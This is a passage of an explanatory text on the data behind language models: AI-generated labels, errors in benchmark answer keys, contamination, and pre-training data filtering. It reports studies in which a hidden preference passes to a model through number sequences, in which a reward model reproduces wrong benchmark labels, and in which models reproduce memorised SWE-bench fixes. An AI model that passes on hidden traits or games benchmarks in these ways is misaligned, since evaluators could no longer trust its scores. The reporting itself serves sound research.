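One reason for Appen's difficulties is that a model can now do much of the simple labelling. In 2023, Fabrizio Gilardi, Meysam Alizadeh and Maël Kubli compared ChatGPT with crowd workers on 6,183 tweets and news articles, using tasks such as deciding whether a tweet was relevant to a subject or what position it took. They counted a label as correct if it matched the one given by trained research assistants. Given instructions but no examples, ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers. It cost less than a third of a cent per label, about a thirtieth of what the crowd workers cost. Models have improved greatly since then, and there seems to be little reason to hire crowd workers first for this kind of work. But Gilardi's team still needed the research assistants' labels to find out whether ChatGPT or the crowd workers were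 more accurate.

Models can also replace the people who rank replies. In 2023, Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google repeated the reward-model procedure on summaries, with a language model choosing the better summary of each pair. Here too, people judged the final results. They preferred the resulting model's summaries to those of a model without this stage 71% of the time, compared with 73% when people had done the ranking. When they compared the model trained on AI rankings directly with the one trained on human rankings, they liked the two equally.

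The pattern of errors in a model's labels matters more than their number. Different crowd workers make different mistakes, so a majority vote removes many of them, but a model tends to make the same mistake every time. Suppose a researcher compares equal numbers of posts from two parties to see which is more hostile, and 20% of each party's posts are hostile. The model finds every hostile post, but it also flags 20% of the first party's harmless posts, because that party's supporters often use sarcasm, and 5% of the second party's. It will therefore label 36% of the first party's posts as hostile and 24% of the second's. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which most people would accept, and labelling a million more posts would only make the researcher more confident in a difference that doesn't exist.

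Naoki Egami and colleagues showed in 2023 that model-generated labels can distort conclusions even when they are 80–90% accurate, and proposed a correction that requires a random sample of expert labels. In 2025 Joachim Baumann and colleagues measured how often such labels lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models redo 37 annotation tasks from published social science and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. About a third of the conclusions were wrong with the best models, and about half with small models. These errors include missed effects as well as false ones, and newer models would presumably do better.

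When developers train one model on another's output, errors can spread that people reading the data would not notice. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the numbers, and it chose the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect appeared only when the two models shared a base model. Checking the examples by hand could not have removed it, because they contained only numbers.

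Labels from people may also pass on a language model's habits. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues asked crowd workers to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. A developer who pays extra for human writing to avoid those habits may get them anyway.

It is sensible to have experts write the rules, let software apply them, and use a modest number of careful labels to check whether the rules work. The newspaper reporter 姚 (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, describes how Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York did this with Snorkel AI. Specialists wrote eight rules for finding patients with HER2-positive cancer in medical records, then improved the rules using 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The final system was right 93% of the time. Snorkel used to sell labelling tools and now mainly sells finished datasets.

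### Fewer labels at a higher price

Nobody publishes a count of all the labels people produce, so we can only judge whether the total has grown from money and hours. OpenAI needed about 40 contractors for InstructGPT in 2022, and Mercor alone now appears to pay for the equivalent of several thousand full-time experts. Spending on human data has therefore grown, even though each task needs far fewer labels than it did before pre-training. According to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, the human work has moved to the stages of training after pre-training. Models now produce many of the cheap labels. *iMerit's Radha Basu on how AI is reshaping India's data annotation jobs* (Ananthu, 2026), an interview with the head of the Indian annotation company iMerit, also reports a shift towards specialised expertise, including testing models and looking for ways to make them misbehave, though iMerit has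 an interest in that being true.

The spending may not last. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, notes that AI developers have cut back on data companies from time to time, and that Scale AI missed its revenue and profit targets in one year. Mercor forecasts that model developers will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. It expects the rest to come from start-ups and large companies that want to test and train models for their own work. Experts are paid to write tasks that current models fail, and such tasks become harder to find as models improve.

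## Is a small, accurate test better than a large, noisy one?

Pre-training has reduced the number of labels developers need for training, but they still need labelled questions to measure how good a model is. A test can mislead them in two ways. Its questions are only a sample of the possible questions, so a model's score depends partly on chance. The test may also have faults, such as wrong answers in its key. Adding questions reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't reduce the error from faults that the new questions share with the old ones.

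### How much of a score is luck

The standard error measures the effect of luck. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

In about 95% of samples, a model's score lies within 1.96 standard errors of what it would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. At 80% accuracy on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, so the margin is about 3.5 points either way. With 5,000 questions, the margin is 1.1 points. Because the number of questions is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many.

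Testing two models on the same questions removes some of the luck, since an easy set helps both. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. Suppose model A scores 82% and model B scores 80%, with only A right on 7% of the questions and only B right on 5%. On a 500-question test, that means 35 questions favor A and 25 favor B, a split that luck could easily produce between two equally good models. A researcher would need about 2,300 questions to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real lead of this kind.

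In 2020, Dallas Card and colleagues found that several tasks in GLUE, a popular collection of language tests, had test sets that were too small. On those tasks, most comparisons with the best existing system had less than a four-in-five chance of detecting a real improvement. Small tests also exaggerate reported gains, because only an unusually large gap looks convincing on them.

### Wrong answers in the key

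Now suppose that a yes-or-no test has the wrong answer in its key for a share e of the questions, scattered at random. A model with true accuracy p then scores

measured accuracy = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

because it gets credit for right answers where the key is right and for wrong answers where the key is wrong. The table compares model A, which is right 92% of the time, with model B, which is right 90% of the time, on two tests. (The margins assume that the models' mistakes are unrelated.) The last row changes one thing about B.

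| Test | A's score | B's score | A's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 questions, key all correct | 92.0 | 90.0 | 2.0 ± 3.5 |
| 5,000 questions, 10% of the key wrong at random | 83.6 | 82.0 | 1.6 ± 1.1 |
| 5,000 questions, 10% of the key wrong, and B gives the same wrong answer half the time | 83.6 | 86.0 | −2.4 ± 1.2 |

The large, noisy test gives both models the wrong score, but it is better for choosing between them because it detects a difference that the small, accurate test can't. In the last row, however, B has learned to make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key. Its true accuracy is 86%, six points below A's, yet it still scores higher. As with the model that labelled hostile posts, more data would only make the wrong result look more certain. A large, noisy test may therefore be good enough if its errors are random, but it can be worse than having no test if some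 models share those errors.

### Guessing the answer from half the question

An early sign that the faults have a pattern came from SNLI, a dataset for which crowd workers read captions and wrote sentences that must, might or cannot be true of the scene. In 2018 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. It labelled 67% of the test pairs correctly, even though the correct label depends on the caption. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 34%.

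The classifier had learned the workers' habits. To write a sentence that could not be true, they often used "nobody" or "no". For one that had to be true, they used general words such as "outdoors" or "animal", and for one that might be true, they added a detail, such as the reason for someone's action. When Gururangan's team tested leading systems only on the pairs that the classifier had got wrong, scores fell from about 85% to about 70%. SNLI's test set has about 10,000 pairs, so the sampling error on an 85% score is less than a point, but another 10,000 pairs from the same workers would have contained the same habits.

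In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller counted wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. A program flagged the labels that a trained classifier rated least likely, and crowd workers checked them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, with 2.9% wrong in the IMDb film reviews and about 6% in ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Larger networks were more likely to reproduce the wrong labels. ImageNet had too few errors to rank the wrong network first, but with about six percentage points more, a larger network would have outscored a smaller one that was more accurate.

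Samuel Bowman, one of SNLI's creators, and George Dahl of Google proposed four requirements for a good benchmark that year. A high score should mean that a system can do the task on the kind of text the test covers. The labels should be accurate and unambiguous, and there should be enough questions to detect the differences that matter. The test should also expose harmful social biases instead of rewarding them. Bowman and Dahl therefore considered both accuracy and size necessary.

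### Correcting the key

Models now make so few mistakes that a benchmark's answer key can contain more errors than a model's answers do. In 2026, several teams corrected well-known benchmarks, and their corrections show directly how much the errors had mattered.

The worst case is text-to-SQL testing, in which a program turns a plain question into a query in SQL, the standard database language. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, used an AI agent to flag suspicious answers and SQL experts to judge them. They found errors in 52.8% of the questions in one benchmark, BIRD Mini-Dev, and in 62.8% of the 121 questions with published answers in another, Spider 2.0-Snow. One question asked which schools had the most pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query also counted kindergarteners. Another query gave a latitude where the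 database expected a longitude.

They then corrected 100 questions drawn at random from BIRD's 1,534 development questions and retested 16 systems. One of them, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. They compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Before correction, the ranking on the 100 questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full set, so the sample represented the full set fairly well. The rankings before and after correction had a correlation of 0.32, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with 16 systems. The corrected ranking is also uncertain, because each of the 100 questions is worth one percentage point. But if the corrected order is even roughly right, the old leaderboard gave almost no help in choosing a system.

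Errors were nearly as common in two benchmarks for translating English sentences into formal logic, but they changed the rankings less. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) found wrong formulas in 42.5% of FOLIO's 275 validation examples and in 42 of 100 examples from MALLS, whose formulas GPT-4 had written. Three models' scores rose by 11 to 23 points once the researchers corrected the formulas.

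| Model | FOLIO, original key | FOLIO, corrected key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.4 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 47.5 | 58.5 |

The models' ranking stayed the same, but the best model's lead over the next grew from 2.5 points, well within the margin of error for 275 questions, to 12.7. The formula for random errors predicts this, since a wrong answer key lowers a good model's score more than a poor one's. Some of the gain may instead have come from the researchers' corrections to the list of symbols that each model received with the sentence.

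In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) tested 103 image classifiers on ImageNet-Hard, a collection of photographs that an earlier model had failed to classify. Correcting the labels changed the scores more than the rankings. On a sample of the benchmark, about 95% of pairs of models kept the same order after the correction (Kendall's τ = 0.90). In the half of the benchmark that came from ImageNet, none of the ten best models moved by more than two places.

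The size of the change in scores depended on how answers were marked. Under lenient marking, which accepts the corrected labels as well as the original one, the best model's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. Under strict marking, which accepts only what people had found in the photograph, it rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change that could be due to chance. Lenient marking can only raise scores, but strict marking can also lower them because it removes credit for matching a wrong label. The best model lost credit for 13% of the answers previously marked correct.

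Guo's classifiers range from ordinary networks trained on ImageNet to models trained on billions of images, so they probably differ in ability far more than 16 systems competing on one leaderboard. Errors in the answer key reorder models that are close in ability, and those are the models people most often use a ranking to compare.

### Errors that some models share

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong keys without correcting them by hand first. They collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. Their method comes from the study of school exams, and describes each question by a curve:

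P(correct) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises from 0 to 1, so the chance of a correct answer rises from c for the weakest models to d for the strongest. On a sound multiple-choice question with four options, c is about 0.25, from guessing, and d is close to 1. If the answer key is wrong, the chance of matching it falls from about 0.25 for the weakest models to 0 for the strongest. Land and Bikel fitted each question with d = 1 and again with d = 0, and flagged it if the d = 0 curve fitted the answers better.

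GPT-5.4 judged that 95% of the 200 questions the method flagged most strongly had wrong labels, after weighing the opinions of several strong models. If strong models share a misconception, this procedure will count a correct label as wrong, so the 95% is probably somewhat too high.

Most of the errors looked systematic. Many came from mechanical rules for building a test. One benchmark pairs a short, correct answer with a longer one containing a deliberate mistake, but sometimes the short answer has so little detail that the longer one is still better. Other errors came from questions copied unchecked from older benchmarks, and some questions had no single best answer.

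Land and Bikel may have found a model that had picked up these errors, like model B in the earlier example. Skywork-Reward V2, a reward model that ranked high on one public leaderboard, matched the wrong labels 78% of the time, while other reward models matched them 38% of the time. Its developers may have trained it on data that overlapped with the benchmarks, or chosen the version that did best on them, but it isn't possible to tell which from its answers alone.

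### Hard questions collect mistakes

Makers of hard tests often start with many questions and keep only those that current models get wrong. This also keeps questions whose answer key is wrong, since a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Guo measured the effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which other researchers had relabelled from scratch. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, compared with 61% for the 1,892 photographs on which all 66 classifiers were marked wrong.

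A simple relation explains the jump:

share of wrong labels among the kept questions = π × c / f

In this formula π is the original share of wrong labels, f is the share of all questions that the makers keep, and c is the share of wrongly labelled questions that they keep. Here π is 11.1%, f is 3.8% and c is about 21%. Only about 1.7% of the correctly labelled photographs survived, so wrongly labelled ones were some 12 times as likely to stay in the set. Every time the makers tighten the filter, correct questions drop out faster than faulty ones. People can undo the damage by checking the labels that remain. When Guo kept only hard photographs on which two independent relabellings confirmed the original label, models that had not helped to select them scored 44%, up from 22%, and the test was still hard.

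Humanity's Last Exam went through a filter of this kind, but many faults got past the human reviewers. According to Scale Labs, its contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes. In *HLE-Verified*, a 2026 Alibaba study by Zhai, Wang and colleagues, specialists examined all 2,500 questions, using repeated attempts by strong models as extra evidence. They passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and left 689 undecided, often because an answer depended on disputed conventions or on expertise they lacked. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the corrected set, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

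In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, replaced Humanity's Last Exam in its combined index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version from the exam's original makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. That is less than half as many as the original, so luck affects the scores more. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, GPT-6 Astra 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so Opus 5.5's four-point lead is close to what luck could produce. On the 500 knowledge questions, Opus 5.5 scored 58% and Astra 50%, with margins of over 4 points.

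### SWE-bench Verified

Careful checking before release does not guarantee a good test either, as the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, gives a model real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, asks it to fix the code, and then runs tests it has not seen. Some of those tests rejected correct fixes, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers checking each one. In August 2024 it published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon quoted scores on it in nearly every major model release.

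In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the hidden tests required details that a good solution need not have. For example, one task was to write a tool that reads Python's type hints, and the tests rejected every solution without a function named `get_annotation`, though the task description did not include that name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things missing from the description, such as fixes for three bugs when it covered only one.

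The 138 tasks were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% does not apply to all 500. But it means that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, were faulty. If nobody could pass those 82, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months before. Faulty tasks would therefore account for most of the gap between the best score and 100%.

Some models were passing the faulty tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI's staff considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the task does not specify but that the project added in a later version. This is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The projects, their bug reports and their fixes are public, and developers train on public code. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe other models about each task over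 15 turns, and found that every model tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or fixes. Given only a task's reference number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix, including the line numbers.

Faulty tests had lowered the scores and contamination had raised them, by amounts that nobody could separate. More tasks from the same projects would have had both problems. Better checking would not have fixed the contamination, because a task with a perfect test is just as easy to memorise. Developers can try to remove test answers from training text, but keeping the test private is more reliable. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. By October 2026, tests with private questions or answers made up 60% of Artificial Analysis' index.

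### Repairing labels for testing and for training

Word-sense disambiguation means choosing which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence, such as whether "bank" refers to a river or to money. For years the best systems scored between 79% and 83% on the standard tests, and researchers assumed that they needed better systems. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, suspected that the labels were at fault. They started from a test that other researchers had already corrected once and used a group of models to pick out doubtful questions. Three lexicographers then reviewed those questions independently, which led to 211 changed labels and 56 deleted questions. The best models score about 95% on the repaired test, and the scores of the top three developers' models are too close to rank.

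They then did the same for training data, using strong language models to relabel SemCor, the collection on which most systems for this task train. Three older systems retrained on the new labels all improved by several points on test sets that the relabelling had not touched. Since only the labels differed, at least part of the long plateau had come from mistakes in the training examples. Guha and colleagues had found no clear benefit from deleting doubtful solutions in their reasoning sets, but deletion, unlike relabelling, shrinks the training set.

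Some of the remaining questions have no single right answer. On the hardest ones, agreement among the three lexicographers was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, because the dictionary draws finer distinctions than experts can apply consistently. When Philippov and colleagues merged neighbouring meanings, the lexicographers agreed more often and the models also scored higher. Requiring one correct answer for such questions adds noise however carefully the experts work.

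### When size is still needed

Accurate tests have become small, partly because experts are expensive. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' description of its methods, lists 66 tasks for Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well models work through a computer's command line, and 40 questions for one version of CritPt, a physics test. With 66 tasks, the leading Terminal-Bench 4.0 score of 67% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. On CritPt, GPT-6 Astra led GPT-6.1 Sol by 72% to 69%, a difference of roughly one question. Artificial Analysis runs each Terminal-Bench task three times and each CritPt question five times, which averages out a model's variation between attempts but not the luck of which tasks or questions are in the test. Tests this small can show that one model is far ahead of another, but they can't rank close competitors.

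The number of questions can also overstate the size of a test. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated a study of how often models reject correct programs. One of its sources had 533 items but only 91 distinct programming problems, so a model that misunderstood one problem could lose marks for it several times. A score of 80% would have a margin of error of 3.4 points with 533 independent items and 8.2 points with 91. The true margin lies somewhere between. The published test code for these items also defined its checks but never ran them. With the original labels, six current models appeared to reject 20.3% of correct programs when they also had to explain and fix any fault. The figure was 5.9% after Farrag corrected the labels and left out programs that could not be judged.

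The rarer a failure is, the more trials it takes to measure. A developer who wants to be 95% sure that a model fails less than once in a thousand requests needs to see about 3,000 successes in a row, which a set of 500 questions can't provide, however accurate it is. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested models at Google on 544 easy prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in groups of four similar ones. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently over repeated attempts and similar prompts. A single run doesn't show how quickly small failure rates add up. A model with a 97% chance of success each time gets four independent attempts right only 89% of the time.

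Models can help experts correct a large, noisy test. Brunello and colleagues had a model judge every formula in FOLIO, and people reviewed only the ones it rejected. They had to read less than 20% of the collection to raise the share of correct formulas from 57.5% to 90%. If they read at random, they would have to go through about 76% to find 32.5 of the 42.5 points of error. The model rejected only about 3% of the correct formulas, so reviewers wasted little time. But reviewers who read only what the model rejects will never see an error that the model also makes, and the corrected key will then favour models that make the same error.

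## Does the quality of the unlabelled text matter?

Pre-training text can run to trillions of tokens, too many for people to read. Most of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that has copied web pages since 2007. A copied page may hold one useful article among menus, advertisements and cookie notices, and many pages hold no article at all. The next-word loss weights every token equally, so a token in a cookie notice counts as much as one in a chemistry lesson. Developers therefore use software to choose which pages, and which parts of them, to train on.

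### Reddit votes, rules and resemblance

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only on web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three karma (a score based on readers' votes), and left out Wikipedia. The votes worked as free labels, like the star ratings on film reviews, but they covered only 8 million pages.

Rules can filter text from the whole web. In 2019 Colin Raffel and colleagues at Google built C4, the dataset they trained T5 on, from one month of Common Crawl. Their program dropped lines that did not end in a punctuation mark. It also dropped pages that were very short or contained a curly bracket (a sign of computer code) or any word on a list of obscenities. Without these rules the dataset was about eight times as large, but models trained on it did worse on every group of tasks. But in 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that the list of obscenities had removed a disproportionate amount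 of text by and about minorities.

For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues trained a classifier to tell Reddit-linked pages, Wikipedia and books from unselected web pages. It gave each page in Common Crawl a score s between 0 and 1 for its resemblance to the chosen text, and the researchers kept the page with probability

(2 − s)^(−9)

A page with a score of 1 always stayed. A page with a score of 0.9 stayed 42% of the time, one with 0.5 stayed 2.6% of the time, and one with 0 had a 1 in 512 chance of staying. The random draw let in a few pages unlike anything in the chosen text. The researchers also decided how often each source would appear in training, so GPT-3 was trained on Wikipedia more than three times over but on less than half of the filtered web pages.

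Copies of the same text are a separate problem, because a model trained on a passage thousands of times learns to reproduce it. Katherine Lee and colleagues (2022) found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4. In RealNews, a collection of news articles, 13.63% of the documents were near-copies of others (quoted in the tutorial *Pretraining data curation*). After Lee's team removed the copies, newly trained models reproduced their training text about a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy.

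### What each step is worth

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, has published its whole pipeline for processing web text, along with experiments on each step. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) processed 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. To judge a step, they trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on equal amounts of text from before and after it, and compared the models' average scores on eight tests. Because every model read the same number of tokens, these experiments measure how useful the text is per token, but not the effect of having less text after a step.

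| Text remaining | Tokens |
| --- | --- |
| English pages that pass basic rules | 36 trillion |
| After removing near-copies within each snapshot | 20 trillion |
| After stricter rules (FineWeb) | 15 trillion |
| Pages that a classifier rates as educational (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 trillion |

The first step is to extract the text. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version of each page, but it includes too many menus, and models did clearly better when trained on text that a more careful program had extracted from the original page code. Next, a small classifier estimates the probability that each page is in English and drops pages that score below 0.65. A blocklist removes adult sites, and simple rules remove pages with too few words or too much repetition.

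The next step is to remove copies. Exact copies are very common and easy to find. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a dataset drawn from twelve years of Common Crawl, reports that removing them cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Finding near-copies by comparing every pair of pages would take far too long, so Penedo and colleagues used a method called MinHash. It takes every sequence of five consecutive words on a page and uses a hash function to turn each one into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same sequence. The program keeps only the smallest number. If two pages have 75% of their sequences in common, there is a 75% chance that they get the same smallest number.

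FineWeb's program does this with 112 hash functions, arranged in 14 groups of 8, and treats two pages as copies if all eight numbers match in at least one group. For two pages that share a proportion s of their sequences, that happens with probability

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The chance that two pages share at least one group of numbers is 5% if they are half alike, 77% if they are 75% alike, and over 99.9% if they are 90% alike. The program never has to compare two pages directly, because it only looks up which pages share a group.

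Penedo and colleagues first removed near-copies across all 96 snapshots, starting with the newest, which left 4 trillion tokens. Models trained on the result were hardly better than before. In a snapshot from 2013, the procedure had removed 90% of the text, and a model trained on the removed text did better than one trained on the remaining 10%, which contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. This is probably because good pages stay online for years, so the procedure kept them in later snapshots and deleted them from older ones. Removing copies only within each snapshot worked better, although a page that stays online can then appear dozens of times. The researchers suspect that most of the benefit of removing copies comes from deleting text that recurs hundreds of thousands of times.

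They used the same 2013 snapshot to improve C4's rules. The rule against lines without final punctuation helped the most but removed about 30% of all tokens. In the worse part of the snapshot, many pages had fewer than 12% of their lines ending in punctuation. The new rule drops only those pages, which removes 10% of the tokens. Together with two similar rules about repeated and very short lines, it removed 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

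Rules like these suit ordinary prose, but code and formulas have few complete sentences. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a common set of rules would have deleted 80–88% of the tokens from web pages on science, code and mathematics, or about 1.8 trillion tokens (13% of the pool). Beam's developers instead sorted the pages by subject and gave each subject its own rules.

### How a classifier judges a page

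To make FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues asked the large open model Llama 3 70B to rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They told it to think of primary and middle school, so that it would not simply favour research papers. Running so large a model on all 15 trillion tokens would cost too much, so they trained a cheap imitation. An existing small model converts each page into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a linear regression turns those numbers into a rating:

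rating = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

The x's are the numbers that represent the page, and the researchers fitted b and the w's to 410,000 of Llama's ratings. They rounded each result and kept pages that scored 3 or more. Even this imitation of Llama's ratings took 6,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips.

After training on 350 billion tokens, the FineWeb-Edu model scored 37% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, compared with 33% for the FineWeb model. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it scored 57% against 46%. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after only 38 billion tokens, whereas a model trained on the next best public dataset needed about 300 billion, roughly eight times as many. But Penedo and colleagues discarded over 90% of FineWeb to make FineWeb-Edu.

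Filtering for "quality" in this way also helps with only some kinds of text and tests. The classifier favours education and history and reduces the share of text on business, entertainment and travel. The model trained on ordinary FineWeb was better at predicting text from Reddit and Twitter, while the FineWeb-Edu model was better on Wikipedia, academic papers and code. The researchers chose the cutoff of 3 as a compromise between tests of knowledge and tests such as HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most likely continuation of an everyday scene.

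In the same year, Jeffrey Li and colleagues created DataComp for Language Models (DCLM), a contest in choosing training text. They supplied 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, fixed training recipes and 53 tests, so that competitors would change only the data. Their own entry filtered the text with fastText, a classifier not much more complicated than the film-review program that adds up one number per word. They trained it to distinguish ordinary web pages from instruction-tuning examples and answers on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Keeping the 10% of documents with the highest scores left 3.8 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens scored 64% on MMLU. Llama 3 8B scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much computing.

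DCLM's classifier scores text by how closely it resembles clear explanations and helpful replies. Li's team chose those examples because they led to better test scores than the alternatives they tried, and most of the tests consist of questions with short answers. The classifier would give a low score to a poem or a page of local gossip, however good.

### Marin's mixture

Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, decides how often to use each kind of page instead of using a filter to keep or discard it. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes the pipeline as of September 2026, which starts from 152 open datasets containing 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Most of the tokens come from a few large datasets, and many of those trace back to the same Common Crawl pages. Removing duplicates across all the datasets eliminates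 2.33 billion documents, which contain 2.13 trillion tokens.

Next, to keep test answers out of the training data, Marin's program deletes every document that shares a sequence of 13 words with a benchmark. This removes another 13.66 billion tokens, about 0.05% of the total. Some of this overlap has an ordinary cause, since Held notes that the part of a dataset labelled for training may contain another benchmark's test questions. Exact matching still misses questions that somebody has reworded or translated.

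The program then sorts the remaining documents into 200 buckets, one for each combination of 40 topics and five quality bands, with separate cutoffs for code, prose and mathematics. Documents in the low bands can stay, because much of the text a model will process in use is messy too. The Marin team trained just over 1,000 small models, each on a different mixture of the buckets, and measured their benchmark scores. They then fitted a regression that predicts the score from the 200 proportions, and used it to choose the mixture for the large model. This judges the quality of a bucket by whether adding text from it raises scores, which is more practical than judging it by resemblance. But there are only about five runs for each proportion, so the estimates for single buckets must be rough, and they come from models far smaller than the one that will be trained on the mixture.

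In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write the programs that select documents. An agent wrote a program, trained a small model on the selected documents for about ten minutes, looked at the result and wrote another program. Each program had to choose 2.6% of the documents in ClimbMix, a pool of 400 billion tokens that Nvidia had already curated. The table shows the loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. This is the usual loss, calculated with base-2 logarithms and divided by the length of the text in bytes.

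| How the documents were chosen | 125-million-parameter model | 1.3-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 0.9484 | 0.7055 |
| DCLM's classifier, adapted to this pool | 0.9954 | 0.7499 |
| Best program found by searching for low loss | 0.9475 | 0.7065 |

Choosing documents with DCLM's classifier gave a higher loss than choosing them at random. The comparison slightly favours random selection, because Meng and colleagues measured the loss on other text from ClimbMix, which a random sample is bound to resemble. But on a set of 22 tasks, the classifier's selection was also no better than a random one at any size. The agents' best program cut the small model's loss by only 0.1%, and the advantage disappeared at the largest size. That program also chose a third of its documents at random to keep the selection varied. There seems to be little to gain by choosing among the documents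 in a well-curated collection.

### Better text or better models?

Many steps of curation that each help a little might together contribute more than all the improvements in model design. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggested that most of what people call software progress might come from better data. The essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argued this in more detail, though it noted signs that new model designs had begun to contribute more.

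In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han published an experiment on this question. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one public recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text, then trained models using combinations of recipe and collection. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of Reddit-linked pages, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model's results.

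They counted computing in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), using the standard approximation

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. They used five budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOPs. For each budget, recipe and collection, they looked for the best division between a larger model and more text. They could not compare the models by their loss, because the text itself differed, so they used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

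The study measured each improvement by how much less computing the newer version needed to reach the same score. If a model trained on the 2019 text needs 10¹⁹ FLOPs to reach some score and one trained on the 2025 text needs 8.3 × 10¹⁷, the saving is 12-fold. At the largest computing budget, the actual savings from 2019 to 2025 were 12.0-fold for the text and 3.7-fold for the model recipe, so the saving factor for text was 3.24 times as large.

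At a common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOPs is enough to train a model with 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Even the 2019 collection is larger than that, so most of the saving from text must come from its content rather than its quantity.

Patel and Han also checked whether good text needs a modern recipe to be useful. At 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs they trained all 49 combinations of recipe and collection, and fitted

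score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the text

This explained 88% of the variance in the scores. The other 12% comes from interactions between recipe and text and from chance, which surely played some part because each combination was run only once. Changing both the text and the recipe cut the computing needed by about 1.57-fold a year, or roughly 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate savings, 12.0-fold for the text and 3.7-fold for the recipe, would give 44-fold. A team that already has the 2025 text therefore gains less than 3.7-fold from the newer recipe, and one that already has the recipe gains less than 12.0-fold from the text.

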